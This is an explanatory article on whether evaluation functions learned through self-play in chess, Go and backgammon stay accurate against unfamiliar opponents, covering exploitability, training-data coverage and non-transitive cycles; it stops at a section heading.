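# Do evaluation functions learned from self-play hold against other opponents?

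## What is an evaluation function, and how does a program learn one by playing itself?

An evaluation function takes a position in a game and returns a number for how good that position is for one side, often an estimated chance of winning. Programs that play games such as chess, Go and backgammon use these functions to choose moves. For decades people wrote them by hand, with help from strong players. Many of the strongest programs now learn them through self-play, training on games against current or earlier copies of themselves. This method has produced programs that play chess and Go well beyond the human level. But a program trained this way learns from games against one kind of opponent, with its own habits and weaknesses, so its estimates may not be accurate against opponents that are stronger, weaker or simply different.

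### Looking ahead and stopping

With perfect play, every chess position is either a win for one side or a draw. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) starts from this fact, which holds for any finite game without chance or hidden information. An exact evaluation function would return +1 for a won position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one, and a program that had it could play perfectly by looking one move ahead and choosing the move with the highest value. The matchstick game Nim has such a function. If you write the pile sizes in binary and line them up in columns, the player to move is in a lost position exactly when every column has an even number of ones.

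Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for chess. The alternative is to follow every line of play to its end and work backwards. With about 30 legal moves in a position, one move by each side gives roughly a thousand continuations, and forty moves by each side give about 10^120. A machine that checked one line per microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. Go has about 10^172 positions, according to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022), compared with Shannon's estimate of roughly 10^43 for chess.

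So the program looks ahead as far as its time allows, stops, and estimates. Shannon offered a formula as an illustration. If Δ stands for White's number minus Black's, so that ΔQ is White's lead in queens, it comes to this:

$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + \tfrac{1}{10}\,\Delta M + \dots$$

Shannon's function counts a queen as nine pawns, a rook as five, and a bishop or knight as three. D, S and I are the numbers of doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are weaknesses, and M is the number of available moves. The king's value of 200 is an artificial way of making checkmate outweigh everything else. The exact function has only three possible values, but this one gives a graded score. Shannon thought this was appropriate because a queen's lead is an easy win and a pawn's lead may be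 a very hard one, even if perfect play would win both. However, a graded score is useful only because players make mistakes, and how often a pawn's lead wins depends on who the players are.

An evaluation of this kind is misleading in the middle of an exchange. When White's queen captures Black's, White is a queen ahead only until Black recaptures. Shannon therefore combined the function with tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies and applies the function to the positions reached. In a small example, White has three moves, each with three possible replies. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. Minimax is the rule of taking the maximum score on one's own turns and the minimum on the opponent's. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer faster by skipping branches that cannot change it. *Learning to Play* (Plaat,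 2020) traces the pairing of search with an evaluation function from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997.

Search and evaluation together give the program a policy, which is a rule (possibly random) for choosing a move in each position. Self-play learning uses the policy and the evaluation to improve each other.

### Moving each estimate towards the next

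Suppose a program has only the rules and the result of each game it plays. To learn which positions are good, it must divide the credit or blame for each result among all the positions that led to it. Temporal-difference learning does this by comparing successive estimates. If the program rates a position at 0.5 and the position one move later at 0.6, the first estimate was probably too low.

Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, used a version called TD(λ) to train TD-Gammon, a neural network that plays backgammon. The network's output $Y_t$ is its estimate at step $t$ of the game, and its weights $w$ are the adjustable numbers that determine that output. After each move they change by

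$$w_{t+1} - w_t = \alpha\,(Y_{t+1} - Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

The term in brackets is the temporal difference, the new estimate minus the old one. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ gives the direction to shift the weights to raise the estimate for position $k$, and the small constant $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the current difference corrects the estimates for earlier positions. Information about winning and losing enters at the end of the game, when the actual result $z$ replaces the next estimate and the last difference is $z - Y_f$, where $Y_f$ is the final estimate.

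A short game shows the effect of λ. Suppose the estimates for White are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4, and White then wins, which counts as 1. The differences between successive values are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.6. With λ = 0, the rule pulls the first estimate only towards the second, 0.6. With λ = 1, it adds up all the differences and pulls the first estimate towards the final result, 1. With λ = 0.7, the sum is 0.1 − 0.14 + 0.294, so the target for the first position is about 0.75. *TDLeaf(λ)*, by Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, reports that values around 0.7 are common in backgammon and shows that λ = 1 amounts to an ordinary least-squares fit to the results of the games.

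During training, Tesauro's network chose the moves for both sides. It scored the position that each legal move would produce and played the move with the best expected outcome for the side whose turn it was. Its weights were random at the start, so its play was too. These early games could last several thousand moves, compared with 50 or 60 for human games, but the network still learned from them.

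Baxter and colleagues note that TD(λ) provably converges to near-optimal weights when the evaluation function is linear and the choice of moves does not depend on the weights being learned. A neural network that plays itself breaks both conditions, so this guarantee does not apply. The second condition matters more here because changing the weights changes the moves, which changes the training distribution, or how often each kind of position occurs in the training games. A position that the current policy avoids contributes little or nothing to the estimates.

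### Learning from search

The second method came with AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), which Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained from random play. One neural network, with weights $\theta$, takes a position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s), \qquad v \approx \mathbb{E}[z \mid s]$$

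Here $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities for the possible moves, and $v$ is the expected final result, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. (Without draws, a winning chance of 0.9 corresponds to $v = 0.8$.) Training repeats a loop:

1. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a search, guided by the network, which returns improved move probabilities $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, and it picks its move from those.
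2. The game ends with a result $z$, and the program attaches this result to every position of the game.
3. The network adjusts its weights so that $v$ comes closer to $z$ and $\mathbf{p}$ comes closer to $\boldsymbol{\pi}$.
4. The new network plays the next games.

The quantity to minimise in the third step is

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong forecasts of the result, the second penalises differences between the network's move probabilities and the search's, and the third keeps the weights small. Search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training the network to imitate the search improves it, which in turn improves the search. AlphaZero trained this way on 44 million games of chess and 21 million of Go.

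The search is Monte Carlo tree search. It grows a tree one position at a time. Each step starts at the current position and walks down the tree until it reaches a position that is not yet in it. The network evaluates this new position, and the search averages the evaluation into every position along the path. How the walk chooses its way is easiest to see in KataGo, an open-source Go program that Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, built on the AlphaZero design. At each position it takes the move $c$ with the highest value of

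$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + 1.1\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1 + N(c)}$$

$V(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions searched so far after the move, $P(c)$ is the probability that the network gives the move, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has already tried it. The second part is a bonus for moves that the network gives a high probability but the search has rarely tried. When the search stops, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the share of tries that went to each move. Search effort is commonly measured by the number of these look-ahead steps per move, usually called visits or playouts. AlphaZero used 800 per move in training.

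Silver and colleagues argue that a neural network makes occasional odd errors, and that minimax passes the largest of them up to the root of the tree, while averaging lets them cancel out. Averaging matters for traps because one strong reply among many weak ones barely changes the average until the search concentrates on it. Whether the search does so depends on the network's own estimate of the reply because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the search in ordinary self-play models the opponent with the program's own policy. That model is correct in self-play because the opponent is the program itself.

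KataGo is the running example because its code, networks and training games are public and researchers have studied it closely. Its network has a policy head, which outputs move probabilities, and a value head, which outputs the chance of winning. Other outputs predict the final score and who will own each point of the board. These help the network learn, because a loss alone doesn't show which region the program misjudged. Wu's main run took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. Volunteers have continued the training since November 2020. By November 2026, KataGo's project site listed 106 million further training games. Since August, the run has used transformers, the type of network behind language models. According to the site, KataGo's strength ratings may be slightly inflated because the networks play only other KataGo networks.

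Each self-play game gives KataGo's value head only one result to learn from, so Wu designed the program to play most of its training moves quickly and finish more games. A quarter of the turns got a full search of 600 playouts, later 1,000, and the rest got 100, later 200. The value head therefore learned to predict the results of games between copies of KataGo that mostly moved after a short search. A KataGo that searches for longer in a match is already a somewhat different player from those copies.

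### Three meanings of one number

A program's evaluation of 0.7 for a position could refer to any of three quantities. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer, 2026) uses notation that distinguishes them. In this notation, $V^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s)$ is the expected result from position $s$ when the first player follows policy $\pi_1$ and the second follows $\pi_2$.

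The self-play value $V^{\pi,\pi}(s)$ is the expected result when the same program plays both sides from position $s$. AlphaZero and KataGo train on the results of such games. A self-play evaluation is sound if it is calibrated, meaning that the program should win 70 per cent of the positions it rates 0.7 when it plays against its copy. Anyone with the program can check this by letting it play itself.

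The minimax value is the result when both sides play perfectly:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{\pi_1}\min_{\pi_2} V^{\pi_1,\pi_2}(s)$$

A position's minimax value depends on the game and not on the program playing it. In Go or chess it can only be a win, a draw or a loss, so an evaluation of 0.7 is never exactly correct, and a reasonable standard is that the evaluation should rank the moves correctly. Boige and colleagues measure accuracy and ranking separately, because an evaluation that is too high by the same amount everywhere is inaccurate but still picks perfect moves. Both measurements require a solver that can compute the correct values. The researchers had one for Connect Four and for the connection game Hex on a 7×7 board, but none exists for full-size Go. The minimax value is attractive because a player who follows it exactly is guaranteed at least that result against any opponent.

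The third quantity is $V^{\pi,\sigma}(s)$, the expected result when the program meets some other opponent with policy $\sigma$. Each opponent has its own value, so an evaluation that is accurate for one may be badly wrong for another. In tic-tac-toe, for example, every opening move leads to a draw under perfect play. But after a corner opening, only one of the eight replies, the centre, avoids a loss, compared with four of the eight after a centre opening. The corner is therefore a much better start against someone who replies at random, though the choice makes no difference against an expert. A contributor to a Go forum makes the general point in *Evaluation and Tic-Tac-Toe* that win rates depend on imperfect play and nobody knows the players' error rates.

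A program can also be trained to estimate the minimax value directly. Boige and colleagues did this with approximate value iteration, which ignores who won the training game. It sets the target for each position to the value of the best available move, as estimated by the current network one step ahead. With equal numbers of training examples, this gave more accurate estimates of $V^*$ in both solved games than their version of AlphaZero. But this method also improves the estimates only for the kinds of positions that appear in training, which come from self-play.

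### A trap that the copies miss

A made-up example shows how the three values can differ. A program has two moves. Move A sets a trap that copies of the program fall into nine times in ten, but a player who finds the refutation always wins. Against an opponent who finds it with probability $q$, move A is worth $1 - q$. Move B wins with probability 0.6 against any opponent, which is possible if the game involves dice.

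| | Move A | Move B | Better move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play value (copies refute one time in ten) | 0.9 | 0.6 | A |
| Against an opponent who refutes half the time | 0.5 | 0.6 | B |
| Minimax value | 0 | 0.6 | B |

The program has learned 0.9 for A and 0.6 for B, so it plays A. The 0.9 is a sound forecast for games between copies of the program, but A is the better choice only against opponents who find the refutation less than 40 per cent of the time. An opponent who always finds it wins every game against A, but would win only 40 per cent against B. If the game began at this position, the gap of 0.6 would be the program's exploitability, meaning how much more a best response wins against a policy than perfect play by that policy would allow. Someone who knows this refutation and little else could beat the program yet lose to players whom the program beats. This kind of cycle is called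 non-transitivity.

Further self-play can repair the estimate. In one game out of ten, a copy plays the refutation and wins, and the value head learns that positions after this reply are good for the side that made it. The next time a copy faces the trap, $V(c)$ for the reply is higher, so the search tries it more often, the policy head learns to propose it, and $q$ rises. Suppose the program learns from the latest 1,000 games in which A occurred, and the copies suddenly begin to refute A half the time. After 500 new games, the latest 1,000 include 450 wins from the old games and 250 from the new, so the estimate for A is still 0.7. After 750 new games it has fallen to 0.6, and from then on the program rates B higher.

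At that point the copies largely stop playing A, so they produce little new evidence against it. The estimate may stay a little below 0.6 although the true minimax value is 0, because self-play corrects an error only about as far as needed to change the copies' own choices. That does no harm here, but in a similar position where the alternative is worth only 0.5, the program would fall into the trap again and have to lose more games to correct the estimate.

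If no copy in this example ever played the refutation, every game after A would end in a win and the learned value would go to 1. A million more games would only confirm that value. No step in the training would be faulty, because the loss function compares forecasts with results, and the forecasts would match the results.

The formula above shows why the search may miss the refutation. Suppose the policy head gives the refuting reply a probability of one in a thousand. After 1,000 playouts, the bonus for this untried move is 1.1 × 0.001 × √1000, or about 0.035, which is too small to offset even a modest deficit in estimated value. A deficit is likely because the value head was not trained on any game that continued this way, so its estimate depends on similar positions, all of which the trapper won.

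AlphaZero and KataGo therefore add random noise to the move probabilities at the start of a search. Wu found that this was not always enough, because a good move with a bad first evaluation got no further playouts and stayed undiscovered. KataGo also forces a minimum number of playouts on any move the search has tried, equal to the square root of 2 × probability × total playouts. If noise raises the refutation's probability to 0.05, it gets at least 10 of the 1,000 playouts. This is enough for a refutation that pays off within a few moves. If the refutation needs fifteen exact moves in a row, ten playouts will probably end in positions that the value head still misjudges, and the search will drop it again.

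Self-play is thus good at exposing simple traps. When Wang and colleagues set out to attack KataGo, they expected that training would tend to have found the easy exploits already, and that any remaining ones should be hard to discover. To fix those, someone has to add the missing positions to the training games, which KataGo's developers have done more than once. *Updates and a New Run*, published by Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu developed KataGo, describes a problem from a 1713 Go collection that the available programs could not solve until KataGo trained on it directly. Another network, listed among KataGo's *Extra Networks*, trained for months only on 9×9 positions, including large trees of positions that the main networks had significantly misjudged. It became one of the strongest KataGo networks on that board, but it can probably no longer evaluate other board sizes well.

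## When should a self-taught evaluation hold against every opponent?

A program that knew the exact minimax value of every position would need no practice against unusual opponents. Silver, Huang and colleagues note in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), which introduced AlphaGo, that such values exist for every game of perfect information, in which both players see the whole position. If the players also have opposed interests, a player who chooses moves by these values is guaranteed at least the value of the current position against any opponent. Self-play learns only an approximation of the values, and the guarantee can weaken a great deal even when the approximation is good on average.

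### The minimax guarantee

Let $v^*(s)$ be the minimax value of position $s$ for the program. When the program is to move, $v^*(s)$ is the highest value among the positions it can reach, and the program plays a move that keeps this value. When the opponent is to move, $v^*(s)$ is the lowest value among the positions the opponent can reach, so no reply can lower it. The value therefore never falls during the game, and at the end it equals the result. The program scores at least $v^*$ of the starting position, which is the value of the game. In games with dice, the same holds for the average result.

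This argument does not depend on the opponent's strength, style or knowledge, so it applies even to an opponent who has studied a copy of the program for years.

Perolat, Scherrer and colleagues (2015), in *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, write this value in two equivalent ways:

$$v^*(s)=\max_\mu\min_\nu v_{\mu,\nu}(s)=\min_\nu\max_\mu v_{\mu,\nu}(s)$$

where $\mu$ is the policy of the player who wants a high result, $\nu$ is the opponent's policy, and $v_{\mu,\nu}(s)$ is the expected result when they meet. The second equality goes back to John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. It means that a player who has to reveal a policy first loses nothing by it, provided the policy is a perfect one. Two policies that each do best against the other form a Nash equilibrium.

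Even a perfect evaluation guarantees only a minimum result against every opponent, and a perfect player may score well above it. In poker, according to *StratFormer* (2026), equilibrium play is safe but may not take full advantage of an opponent's systematic mistakes. The guarantee requires two players with opposed interests and a full view of the position. It changes or fails with hidden cards, a third player or shared goals.

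The distance between a real program and this floor is its exploitability. In the notation of Perolat and colleagues, the loss of policy $\mu$ from position $s$ is

$$l(s)=v^*(s)-v_\mu(s),\qquad v_\mu(s)=\min_\nu v_{\mu,\nu}(s)$$

The policy $\nu$ that attains the minimum is a best response to $\mu$. Finding a best response is a simpler kind of problem than finding perfect play. Cui and Du (2022) note in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* that once one player's policy is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary decision problem for the other player, who can treat the fixed policy as part of the environment. An attacker needs to know only what this program does, not what a better player might do in its place.

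A computer can calculate exploitability exactly in small games, such as the test game in *StratFormer*, which has 936 distinct decision situations. Full-size Go and chess are too large for this, so researchers have to search for opponents that beat the program. An opponent that scores more than it could against perfect play puts a lower limit on the program's exploitability, but failing to find one doesn't put an upper limit on it.

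### How errors add up over a game

Suppose the program looks one move ahead and every estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the correct value. If the best move has correct value $v^*$, its estimate is at least $v^*-\varepsilon$. The program may choose another move with the same estimate, but that move's correct value can be $\varepsilon$ lower still, so one decision can lose up to $2\varepsilon$. A lemma in *Policy Optimization for Markov Games* (2022) shows that in a game with a fixed number of steps, the loss to a best response is at most the sum of the worst errors at each step. If the program makes 100 moves and no estimate is off by more than 0.01, each move adds at most 0.02 and the limit is 2. This limit is no help, because a win (+1) and a loss (−1) are also 2 apart.

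In Go and chess, small evaluation errors are harmless as long as the program still ranks the moves correctly. It loses a won game when it rates a lost position above a won one. Whether the evaluation holds against every opponent therefore depends on whether errors that large exist, and whether an opponent can reach the positions where they occur.

Lagoudakis and Parr (2002), in *Value Function Approximation in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, gave what they believed to be the first error bounds for approximate value functions in such games. Their bound depends on the largest difference, over all positions, between the function's value and the value given by its own one-step look-ahead. They added that computing this quantity for a large game is essentially impossible in practice. A developer can instead measure the average error over the positions that come up in training or testing.

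### From average error to worst-case loss

Perolat and colleagues connect this average to the loss against a best response. They study zero-sum Markov games, in which the next position depends only on the current position and the chosen moves, and one player's reward is the other's loss. Turn-based board games are the special case in which only one player chooses at a time.

The algorithms they analyse repeat two steps. The program first chooses a policy that is best according to its current values, looking one step ahead and assuming the worst reply. It then updates the values by looking one or more steps ahead with that policy, again against the opponent's best replies. Both steps can go wrong. The theorem covers several ways of averaging the errors. For the ordinary weighted average, after many rounds, it comes to

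$$\sum_s\rho(s)\,l(s)\;\le\;\frac{2\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C\,\bar\varepsilon\;+\;\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,C'\,\bar\varepsilon'$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\rho(s)$ is the share of matches that start from position $s$. In chess, all of it sits on the opening position.
- $l(s)$ is the loss to a best response from $s$, so the left-hand side is the program's average exploitability.
- $\bar\varepsilon$ is the average size of the error in the value update. The average weights each position by $\sigma(s)$, the training distribution, and the bound uses the worst round of training.
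- $\bar\varepsilon'$ is the same kind of average for the choice of policy, and measures how far the chosen policy falls short of the best one under the current values.
- $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward that is $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its size.
- $C$ and $C'$ are the mismatch factors, which the technical literature calls concentrability coefficients.

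Each mismatch factor is a weighted average, over the number of moves $j$, of the quantity

$$c(j)=\max_{\text{policies}}\;\max_s\;\frac{\Pr(\text{the game is at } s \text{ after } j \text{ moves})}{\sigma(s)}$$

The numerator is the probability of reaching a position when both players may use any policies, and the denominator is how often that position occurs in training. If some pair of players can always reach a position that makes up a thousandth of the training data, $c(j)$ is at least 1,000. If they can reach a position that never occurs in training, $c(j)$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

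The bound is far too loose to predict the size of losses in real games. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the fraction in front of $C\bar\varepsilon$ is 19,800, so an average error of 0.01 with no mismatch ($C = 1$) would give a limit of 198 on a loss that cannot exceed 2. Perolat and colleagues call the bound highly sensitive to $\gamma$. Go and chess have no discount, but they show that similar bounds exist for undiscounted games that are sure to end.

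The mismatch factor is harder to remove with a better proof. According to *Provably Efficient Policy Optimization for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2021), it can be as large as the number of positions in the worst case, and some dependence on it is unavoidable. Perolat and colleagues could keep it small in their own experiment by drawing up to 10,000 training positions at random from all the positions of Alesia, a betting game in which two players push a token along five squares. Alesia has only about 2,200 positions when each player has a budget of 20. Go has far too many positions for this, so self-play can train on only a selection of them.

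AlphaZero and KataGo also depart from the theorem's assumptions because their value heads learn from the results of games against a copy, while the theorem's update assumes the opponent's best replies. To apply the bound to them, we have to count the whole difference between the value against a copy and the value against best replies as part of the error. The approximate value iteration that Boige and colleagues tested is closer to the theorem's algorithms because it sets its targets by the best available move.

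### One game in 100,000

To see how much the mismatch factor can matter, suppose a certain kind of position occurs in one self-play game in 100,000. The program's evaluation of its winning chance there is 0.95, but its true chance against correct play is 0.05. Suppose also that it could have kept a true chance of 0.95 by avoiding the position. The error of 0.9 adds 0.9 / 100,000 = 0.000009 to the average error per self-play game, but it lowers the program's winning chance by 0.9 against an opponent who reaches the position in every game.

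| How often the opponent reaches the position | Ratio to self-play | Cost per game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 game in 100,000 (a copy of the program) | 1 | 0.000009 |
| 1 game in 1,000 (a player with a different style) | 100 | 0.0009 |
| 1 game in 10 | 10,000 | 0.09 |
| Every game | 100,000 | 0.9 |

A developer would have trouble noticing the error. A test of 10,000 self-play games has less than a 10 per cent chance of including the position. The overall win rate is no more helpful, because chance alone moves it by about $0.5/\sqrt{n}$ over $n$ games, and reducing that noise to 0.000009 would take about three billion games. In a training run of 4.2 million games, the size of Wu's main run for KataGo, the position would come up about 42 times, and getting those 42 wrong would barely affect the network's overall fit to millions of results.

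The direction of the error also matters. If the program rates a good position too low, it avoids the position and gives up any advantage it had there, but the opponent can do little to make this worse. If it rates a bad position too high, it heads for the position, and an opponent who knows better will let it. The mismatch factor is pessimistic in one respect, since it allows for any policies on both sides, including moves the program would never play, while an attacker can use only the errors that the program can be led into. But a program that seeks positions with high estimates tends to find those where the estimate is too high.

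### What the training games must contain

Cui and Du prove that records of perfect play are not enough to solve the problem, even though they contain no bad habits to learn from. They consider two tiny games with the same rules and almost the same payoffs. In each game, the program chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$, the opponent chooses $b_1$ or $b_2$, and the table gives the program's reward.

| | Opponent plays $b_1$ | Opponent plays $b_2$ |
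|---|---|---|
| Program plays $a_1$ | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Program plays $a_2$ | 0 in game 1, 1 in game 2 | 0.75 |

In game 1 the program should play $a_1$, because $b_1$ refutes $a_2$. In game 2 it should play $a_2$, which is worth at least 0.75. Suppose the training data contain every combination except $a_2$ followed by $b_1$. The data then include perfect play for both games but look the same in either game, so more data of the same kind cannot help. The program gives up 0.5 in game 2 if it settles on $a_1$, or 0.25 in game 1 if it settles on $a_2$. Cui and Du note that the example also works when the players take turns, and that version is the trap whose refutation the copies never play.

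Their general result concerns learning from a fixed set of games. To find a perfect policy in every such game, a learner needs data that cover a perfect player on each side against every possible opponent. They also give an algorithm that succeeds with this much coverage. Its policy's error shrinks with $\sqrt{C^*/n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples and $C^*$ is a mismatch factor for these one-sided deviations. If $C^*$ is 100,000 times larger, the algorithm needs 100,000 times as much data for the same guarantee. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) still treats this coverage as both necessary and sufficient. *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation* (2023) notes that it is necessary only in the worst case, and that in some games covering one particular best response is enough.

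The condition doesn't require every possible game, because it leaves out games between two bad players. But it includes games between an excellent player and a very strange one, and self-play produces few of these because both copies play strangely early in training and both play well later. Random noise in the search adds an occasional odd move, but rarely a whole game with an odd plan. Unlike a fixed set of games, self-play lets the program collect whatever is missing, though nothing in particular leads it to do so while its copies keep agreeing with one another.

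### Going round in circles

Self-play can also fail even when training covers every position, because beating the latest copy is not always progress. Rock-paper-scissors is the simplest case. If the first version of a program always plays rock, a second version trained against it learns to play paper, the third learns scissors, and the fourth learns rock again. Each version beats the one before it in every game, but after three rounds the program is back where it started. Every version is also as exploitable as a player can be, since an opponent that always plays the right counter wins every game.

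Fictitious play, which George Brown introduced in 1951, repairs this by changing the opponent. Each player responds to the average of everything the other has played so far. Let two players start with rock and, when two choices are equally good, take the one they have played less. Both then play

rock, paper, paper, scissors, scissors, scissors, rock, rock, rock, paper, paper, paper

and continue in runs of three. After 12 rounds each has played rock four times, paper five times and scissors three times. An opponent who faces this mixture and always plays scissors wins five games, loses four and draws three, for an average gain of 1/12 per game. After $t$ rounds the best possible gain is $1/t$, so it falls to 0.01 after 100 rounds. The mixture approaches one third each, which nobody can exploit.

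Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge to a Nash equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices. The latest response may not converge, and in the example it is still pure rock, paper or scissors after a million rounds. A developer who wants the guarantee therefore has to keep the old versions or train a network to imitate their average.

Convergence can also be extremely slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the remaining gap always shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{t}$. At that rate, making the gap ten times smaller takes 100 times as many rounds. Earlier work had refuted this conjecture only for cases in which someone breaks ties in the least helpful way. Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, found a game with ten choices per player in which no ties occur after the first step and the gap shrinks only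 as $t^{-1/3}$. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, developed a family of such games with the help of ChatGPT and Gemini, and checked the proof by computer. For every whole number $k \geq 2$, the family includes a game in which the gap shrinks as $t^{-1/k}$. With $k = 8$, the game has 76 choices per player, and making the gap ten times smaller takes 100 million times as many rounds.

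These games were designed as worst cases, and ordinary games may behave much better. But even tic-tac-toe has more than 10^567 choices if each complete policy counts as one. Robinson's theorem establishes where the process ends up, but gives little idea of how good a program will be after any practical amount of training.

### Strength and style

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe when training against the latest copy works. They call a game transitive if each player $v$ has a rating $f(v)$ and the result between two players is the difference

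$$\phi(v,w)=f(v)-f(w)$$

In such a game, whatever helps against one opponent helps against all of them. In principle, a learner could even train against a single fixed opponent. In real games, however, win rates flatten out near 100 per cent, so the learner can soon learn nothing more from a much weaker opponent. Self-play solves this by supplying opponents of about the right strength, but it assumes that a version which beats its predecessor also beats all earlier versions.

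The other extreme is the cyclic game, in which each player's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Suppose, for example, that each new version of a program gains 0.1 in skill, and that having a style that beats the opponent's is worth another 0.3. Version 1 favours rock, version 2 paper and version 3 scissors. Each version then beats the one before it by 0.4, but version 3 loses to version 1 by 0.1, because it gains 0.2 from skill and loses 0.3 from style. If style were worth only 0.05, version 3 would beat version 1 by 0.15, and self-play would have produced a program that beats every earlier version.

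The researchers tested self-play on two games chosen for their strong cycles. In Colonel Blotto, two players each divide 10 coins among three areas, and whoever wins the most areas wins. Differentiable Lotto is a similar but smoother game in which players compete for customers on a map. With equal amounts of training, self-play did worst. Training against a uniform mix of all past agents, a form of fictitious play, did much better. The best method trained each useful agent against those it already beat or tied, which preserved different styles of play. Part of self-play's deficit came from the scoring, which counted only its final agent but counted the other methods' whole populations. When the researchers counted all the agents that self-play had produced, it still came last in Lotto but slightly outperformed two of the three alternatives in Blotto.

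Chess and Go might be much less cyclic than these games. Both have a perfect policy that no opponent can beat, so cycles can occur only among imperfect players, but every existing program for full-size boards is presumably imperfect. Balduzzi and colleagues also point out that an agent that seems simply worse than another in tests may belong to a cycle whose third member nobody has seen. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper is the better player.

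### The spinning top

*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the games people enjoy share a shape. If height stands for general strength and width for the amount of non-transitivity, the set of all players looks like a spinning top. The few players who lose to everyone are at the bottom. The middle is wide, with many styles that beat one another in cycles. Towards the top, the cycles shrink and general strength decides the result.

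Czarnecki and colleagues prove that the middle of the spinning top can be enormously wide. In Go, two players can each use half of the board to send about 1,000 bits through the order in which they place 180 stones. One can then design players that announce an identity number, read the opponent's, and look up in a table which of them should lose. The table can arrange the players in a cycle, so Go has cycles with at least 2^1000 members. Such players are contrived, and nobody would meet them in a tournament. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that the proof shows only that cycles exist and does not establish the spinning-top shape. The claim that cycles fade with skill rests on experiments.

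"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" studied nine games, mostly with about 1,000 agents per game. The agents were standard search programs with different search depths and random seeds, including some that tried to lose. For StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game, the paper used agents from the training of DeepMind's program AlphaStar. To measure the variety of styles at each level of strength, it computed a Nash equilibrium over the whole pool, put the agents in that equilibrium into the top group, removed them and repeated the process with the rest. Rock, paper and scissors would all land in one group, but if stronger agents always beat weaker ones, each group would have a single member. The groups were largest at middling strength and became small near the top, as the hypothesis predicts. But the Go experiment used only a 3×3 board, and even there the strongest level contained more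 than one style.

If the hypothesis is right, it helps explain why AlphaZero could improve by playing only itself. Czarnecki and colleagues show in a simplified model that a learner escapes cycles once it trains against at least as many opponents as there are styles near its skill level. In their simulations too, small populations kept cycling, while those above a critical size nearly always reached the best agents. Search and a suitable network let a program start at a high skill level, where there are fewer styles and a few opponents are enough.

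Human games show a similar pattern. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) used more than a billion games from two online chess servers. They found the most non-transitivity in the middle of the rating scale and less at both ends. It peaked between about 1300 and 1700, where most players are rated, so part of the pattern may reflect how many people play at each level. The players were also mostly trying to beat whoever they were paired with.

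Ratings are a poor way to find the exceptions, because a rating averages over a pool of opponents and a program can lead the list while it loses to one of them. An Elo rating estimates playing strength from results, and the gap between two ratings predicts the expected score. *On the Limitations of Elo* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) shows that Elo can put players in the wrong order even without a cycle. Suppose player 1 beats players 2 and 3 in 55 per cent of games, and player 2 beats player 3 in 95 per cent. If all pairs play equally often, player 2 has the highest total score and gets the highest rating, although player 1 wins most of its games against each of the others.

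The shape of the spinning top also depends on which players are in the pool. Suppose a pool has a champion that beats everyone and a middling player that loses only to the champion. A specialist then joins that has learned one way to beat the champion but is otherwise poor, so it loses to the middling player. The three now form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, and the method of Czarnecki and colleagues would put them all into the top group, so a single new player can widen the narrow end. The search programs in their board-game pools differed in depth and luck, but nobody had trained any of them to beat a particular opponent. Researchers later did this in full-size Go, and their results count against the claim.

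## How did the first self-taught programs fare against outsiders?

The theory cannot predict how well a real program will play against unfamiliar opponents, so developers have to test it against some. Between the 1950s and the 1990s, researchers ran such tests on learning programs for checkers, backgammon, Go and chess. Self-play worked far better in backgammon than in the other three games, and the usual explanation is that backgammon uses dice.

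### Checkers: a learner and its frozen copy

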